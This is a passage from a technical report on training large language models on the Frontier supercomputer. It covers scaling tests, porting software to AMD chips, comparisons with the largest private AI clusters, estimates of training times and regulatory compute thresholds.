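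Efficiency stayed high up to 8,192 GCDs and then dropped. Doubling the count from 16,384 to 32,768 GCDs raised the speed by only 35%. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to communication. Each batch in the largest run had 16.8 million tokens and would take roughly half a minute at the measured speed, so the GPUs did far less arithmetic between exchanges than in the 2023 tests. The network's limited capacity between groups of nodes probably slowed the run further, since the job was too big for any one group.

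Communication doesn't explain all of the gap from peak, because a single GCD reached only 125 teraflop/s in the team's test, or 65% of its peak. The largest run reached 22% of peak but 33.8% of that measured rate. The same kind of test gave 90% of peak on an Nvidia A100 and 82% on an H100. On Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, AxoNN reached 1.423 exaflop/s with 6,144 H100s, slightly more than it got from 32,768 GCDs.

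Singh and colleagues used shorter measurements to estimate how long a full training run on two trillion tokens would take with 8,192 GCDs. An 80-billion-parameter model would need 25.5 days, and a 640-billion-parameter model about 15 months. Training the smaller model would use about 630,000 node-hours, which would fit within a typical INCITE award. The larger model would need over 11 million node-hours, more than five times the upper end of the usual range for INCITE awards.

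### Fitting the method to Frontier's links

Xu and colleagues looked for a better way to use sharded data parallelism on Frontier. Standard ZeRO-3 spreads the parameters over every GPU in the job, so the GPUs have to collect each layer over the slow links between nodes. Compared with the DGX A100, a common Nvidia system, a Frontier node has about half the bandwidth to other nodes and a third of the bandwidth between its GPUs.

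The method splits the parameters between the two GCDs of one MI250X, the gradients across the eight GCDs of a node, and the optimiser states across all the GCDs in the job, so the most frequent transfers use the fastest links. It also compresses parameters to 8 bits and gradients to 4 bits before sending them.

With a 20-billion-parameter model on 384 GCDs, this raised throughput by up to 139.8% over ZeRO-3 and 70.7% over ZeRO++, an improved version that already compresses data. In tests of up to 14 billion tokens, training error followed nearly the same curve as with ZeRO-3.

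The gain is large partly because ZeRO-3 is poorly suited to Frontier. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with the mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism that Dash and colleagues used, so its advantage over a well-tuned alternative may be smaller. It also works best for models of up to about 36 billion parameters, because all the parameters have to fit on two GCDs.

### Adapting Nvidia software

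Most software for training large models was written for Nvidia GPUs and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. AMD's equivalent is ROCm. Code written directly in CUDA does not run on AMD chips, so each team had to adapt its tools before training.

Dash and colleagues started from Megatron-DeepSpeed, a program that combines work by Nvidia and Microsoft. They used an automatic tool to convert its CUDA code into HIP, AMD's similar language. Some components normally compile during a run, but this failed under ROCm, so the team compiled them in advance. They worked with AMD to obtain ROCm versions of other Nvidia packages. They also adapted FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating how the tokens in a text relate to one another, which alone improved throughput by up to 30%. A plug-in from Amazon made communication between nodes more stable.

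Problems remained in later work. Singh and colleagues found that training with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's original program, was unstable on Frontier, so they switched to another code base, LitGPT. They also found that one type of matrix multiplication in their 320-billion-parameter model ran at 6% of peak, while others reached 55%, and traced the gap to the order in which the program stored the numbers. AxoNN now times each multiplication in three arrangements during the first batch and keeps the fastest, which cut computing time for this model from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds per batch. Xu and colleagues report that moving ZeRO++ to AMD's chips also took significant effort.

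Unmodified software on Frontier could therefore run much slower than the published speeds. Those speeds depended partly on how mature AMD's software was at the time.

### Short tests and finished models

Dash and colleagues' trillion-parameter run and the AxoNN speed tests each lasted ten batches, which is enough to measure speed, but neither produced a usable model. A full training run takes weeks or months and has to survive hardware failures, and the model may stop improving. A ten-batch test gives almost no information about these problems.

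Researchers have also used Frontier to train models for actual use, though these are much smaller than a trillion parameters. FORGE is a set of open language models for science from Oak Ridge. Singh and colleagues estimate that its developers reached about 29% of peak in a test with a 1.44-billion-parameter version on 2,048 GCDs. Several members of the AxoNN team later trained Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Huginn runs the same block of layers repeatedly before producing each token, so it can do more computation without more parameters. Oak Ridge researchers have also used Frontier for ORBIT, a family of weather and climate models with up to 113 billion parameters.

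Researchers can also use Frontier to continue training another organisation's model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Singh and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama models to study how readily they memorise text. The largest had 405 billion parameters and needed only 128 GCDs, or 16 nodes. After six passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, two 70-billion-parameter models could reproduce the endings of 47% and 67% of the articles word for word, while models with 13 billion parameters or fewer averaged under 1%.

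## How Frontier compares with the largest AI clusters

Frontier is third on the TOP500 list of November 2026, but that list leaves out most of the large machines that companies have built for AI. Frontier ranked first or second among known machines in mid-2022 by peak speed in AI arithmetic. By mid-2026 nearly 40 company sites had overtaken it, and the largest now has about 100 times its 16-bit peak.

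### Why the TOP500 misses most AI machines

Companies have little reason to enter the TOP500. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that running HPL, the TOP500's benchmark, takes engineers and machines away from training or running AI models. A company that wants publicity can write a blog post instead, and many stay vague about their largest clusters to limit what competitors learn.

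Microsoft's Eagle is an exception. TOP500 ranked it seventh in June 2026 with 561 petaflop/s.

Eagle also shows how poorly a double-precision test measures speed at AI. Its HPL score is 41% of Frontier's. Pilz and colleagues give its 8-bit peak as about 29 exaflop/s, twice Frontier's. Its Nvidia H100 chips run half as fast in 16 bits, so its 16-bit peak is about 14.5 exaflop/s, almost the same as Frontier's 14.4. Fugaku, which has no GPUs, comes close to Eagle on HPL but has only about a seventh of Eagle's 8-bit peak.

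### Does the ranking still matter?

In *SC'25 recap*, Lockwood (2025) describes that year's main US supercomputing conference as the first where discussion did not centre on a single performance number. The organisations behind the big new scientific systems all presented them as AI machines first. Lockwood saw their designers facing trade-offs between simulation and AI, and beginning to choose AI. In *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, Stokel-Walker (2026) argues that the rankings are losing relevance because owners of private clusters see HPL as a distraction.

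*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the record low of 27 new systems in November 2026, down from 45 a year earlier, to AI data centres taking up new hardware. That is plausible, but it is unclear from the number alone whether organisations bought fewer machines or just submitted fewer.

Defenders of the TOP500 value it mainly as a long record. One of them, quoted in HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), said that a single benchmark lets people look back over decades of exponential growth, as long as they understand what it measures. At the same conference, Erich Strohmaier of the TOP500 said it helps show where large systems fail to scale and what designers should work on. He noted that growth had slowed since 2017 and did not expect a ten-exaflop/s system by 2030. The Next Platform (2025) calls the list "an important indicator and dataset" but says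 it covers only part of the market.

Some critics think the TOP500 includes too many commercial machines. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, ignores the many entries from cloud and telecoms companies, mostly in China, because they do no real scientific computing. Without them, the list is still a useful but incomplete record of public scientific machines, and it was never designed to count AI clusters.

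### Counting machines by AI performance

Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on the TOP500. A system qualified if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training and had at least 1% of the leading system's peak performance when it opened. They generally estimated performance by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised speed per chip.

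The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies because governments publish more. A single missing cluster could change the ranking, but broad trends are more reliable.

The research organisation Epoch AI, which maintained this dataset, has since replaced it with a census of data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the new one works:

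1. Researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements, permits or satellite images.
2. They identify its cooling equipment in the images and estimate how much heat it can remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use.
3. They work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and divide the power by the amount each chip and its supporting equipment need.
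4. They multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each.

When the owner discloses the type and number of chips, Epoch AI uses those instead. It estimated that the census covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

This method can easily miss small sites, and Epoch AI's power estimates are approximate. About 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site is also not the same as a supercomputer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that the owner can divide a site among several users and run many jobs at once. The census mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use at least 100 megawatts, so Frontier is too old and too small to be included.

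### H100-equivalents

Both datasets express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed. The result for Frontier depends on the number format:

- **In 16-bit arithmetic**, Frontier's peak of 14.4 exaflop/s equals about 14,600 H100s, at 989 teraflop/s each.
- **In 8-bit arithmetic**, an H100 is twice as fast, but Frontier's MI250X chips gain nothing. Epoch AI therefore lists Frontier at 7,283 H100-equivalents.

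The 16-bit figure is a fairer measure of Frontier's hardware, since researchers train on it in 16 bits. The 8-bit figure is more relevant to current AI development if, as Epoch AI believes, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Neither figure accounts for memory, network speed or software. Even so, the 16-bit conversion was about right at the scale of the AxoNN tests, where 6,144 H100s slightly outperformed 32,768 of Frontier's GCDs, which have the 16-bit peak of about 6,300 H100s.

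### Frontier's rank in 2022 and 2026

Pilz and colleagues name Frontier as the leading AI supercomputer of June 2022 and June 2023, based on peak 16-bit performance. In Epoch AI's database, Frontier ranked second when it opened, with 92% of the performance of the cluster Microsoft built to train GPT-4. The rankings differ because the database uses each machine's performance in its fastest number format. The GPT-4 cluster reportedly had Nvidia A100s, which are twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers. In 16 bits, that cluster would have had a peak of about 7.8 exaflop/s, just over half of Frontier's.

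Frontier had lost its lead by March 2025, when the largest known system was Colossus in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with about 14 times Frontier's 16-bit peak. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its data for early June 2026 include 39 sites with working AI chips, the smallest of which had over four times Frontier's 8-bit capacity. Frontier therefore ranked about 40th at best, and probably much lower because the data are incomplete.

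The next table compares Frontier with the five largest sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* at the end of November 2026. The last column assumes that the chips at these sites, like the H100, are half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Power capacity (megawatts) | Multiple of Frontier's 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 101 |
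| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 70 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 56 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 53 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 53 |
| Frontier | US Department of Energy | 7,283 | 40 | 1 |

Colossus 2 has about 31 times Frontier's power capacity, so most of its advantage comes from size. The rest comes from newer chips, which do roughly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt.

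### Public and private shares

Companies' share of the AI computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may be larger, since companies disclose less. The leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the leading company systems by a factor of 2.7.

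Much of the difference is due to money. Frontier and El Capitan each cost about $600 million, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, including the buildings. Companies can also justify building many such sites because they need them to serve customers as well as to train models.

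In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Frontier accounted for about 0.05% of that total.

Pilz and colleagues see two main consequences of private ownership. Academic researchers find it harder to work with the largest models, since renting more than a few thousand chips is often too expensive for them. Governments also know less about what computing capacity exists and how companies use it. Frontier's grants to outside researchers help with the first problem.

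### How long large training runs would take

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26, according to outside estimates. The table shows how long Frontier and Colossus 2 would need for training runs of 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Machine and assumed speed | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 1.38 exaflop/s, as measured with AxoNN on 32,768 GCDs | 84 days | 11.5 years |
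| Frontier, all 75,264 original GCDs at the same 22% of peak | 37 days | 5 years |
| Frontier, 11.4 exaflop/s, its HPL-MxP score | 10 days | 1.4 years |
| Colossus 2, 40% of its 8-bit peak | 2.4 hours | 5 days |

Only the first row is based on a measured training speed, and it assumes that Frontier could sustain the speed of a ten-batch test for months without interruption. The second row is optimistic because efficiency was already falling as the AxoNN team added GCDs. The third is practically a lower limit, since no language model has trained on Frontier at close to its HPL-MxP speed.

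The 40% figure for Colossus 2 is Pilz and colleagues' general assumption about large training runs. The calculation also assumes that SpaceXAI could devote the whole site to one model.

Access to Frontier would be a problem too. The 84-day run would use 8.2 million node-hours, about four times the upper end of the usual range for INCITE allocations. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the same efficiency would occupy every node for five years.

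The largest current training runs are probably bigger than Grok 4's. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training computation grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of 2026 would need at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 46 years on Frontier at its measured speed and about 20 days on Colossus 2.

Frontier is better suited to training several smaller models at once than to training one large model. Nine separate jobs of 8,192 GCDs, each running at the speed AxoNN reached at that size, would together sustain about 5.1 exaflop/s, nearly four times the speed of the largest single run.

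### Regulatory thresholds

Governments have used both the speed of a cluster and the total computation used to train a model to decide which AI projects to monitor. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required organisations to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

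Frontier's peak is 14% of that threshold, or 15% with the nodes added since 2022, so even the world's top-ranked supercomputer of 2022 was far too small to count as a large AI cluster under the order. Colossus reached about twice the threshold by March 2025, even in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the threshold equals about 50,500 H100s. If each site counts as one cluster, 34 of the sites in Epoch AI's data exceeded that level in early June 2026.

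The order also covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which Frontier would need 2.3 years to perform at its measured speed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size is technically possible on Frontier, but it would require an exceptionally large grant.

### Lux and Discovery

Oak Ridge is adding two machines under a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The first, Lux, uses AMD's EPYC CPUs and MI355X GPUs. It entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026).

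The choice of GPU shows that Lux is mainly for AI. AMD rates the MI355X at about 2.5 petaflop/s in FP16 and about 5 petaflop/s in FP8. The FP16 figure is more than six times that of the MI250X in Frontier. The MI355X's double-precision peak is about 79 teraflop/s, lower than the 96 teraflop/s of the MI250X's matrix cores. Lux's TOP500 rank therefore understates its value for AI, as Eagle's does.

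Discovery, the second machine, is Frontier's planned successor and is meant for simulation and AI. When the department announced the deal in October 2025, it expected HPE to deliver Discovery in 2028 and researchers to start using it in 2029. Frontier will remain in use at least through 2027, since INCITE is awarding time on it for that year. Oak Ridge kept Summit running for more than two years after Frontier's debut, so Frontier may also overlap with its successor.
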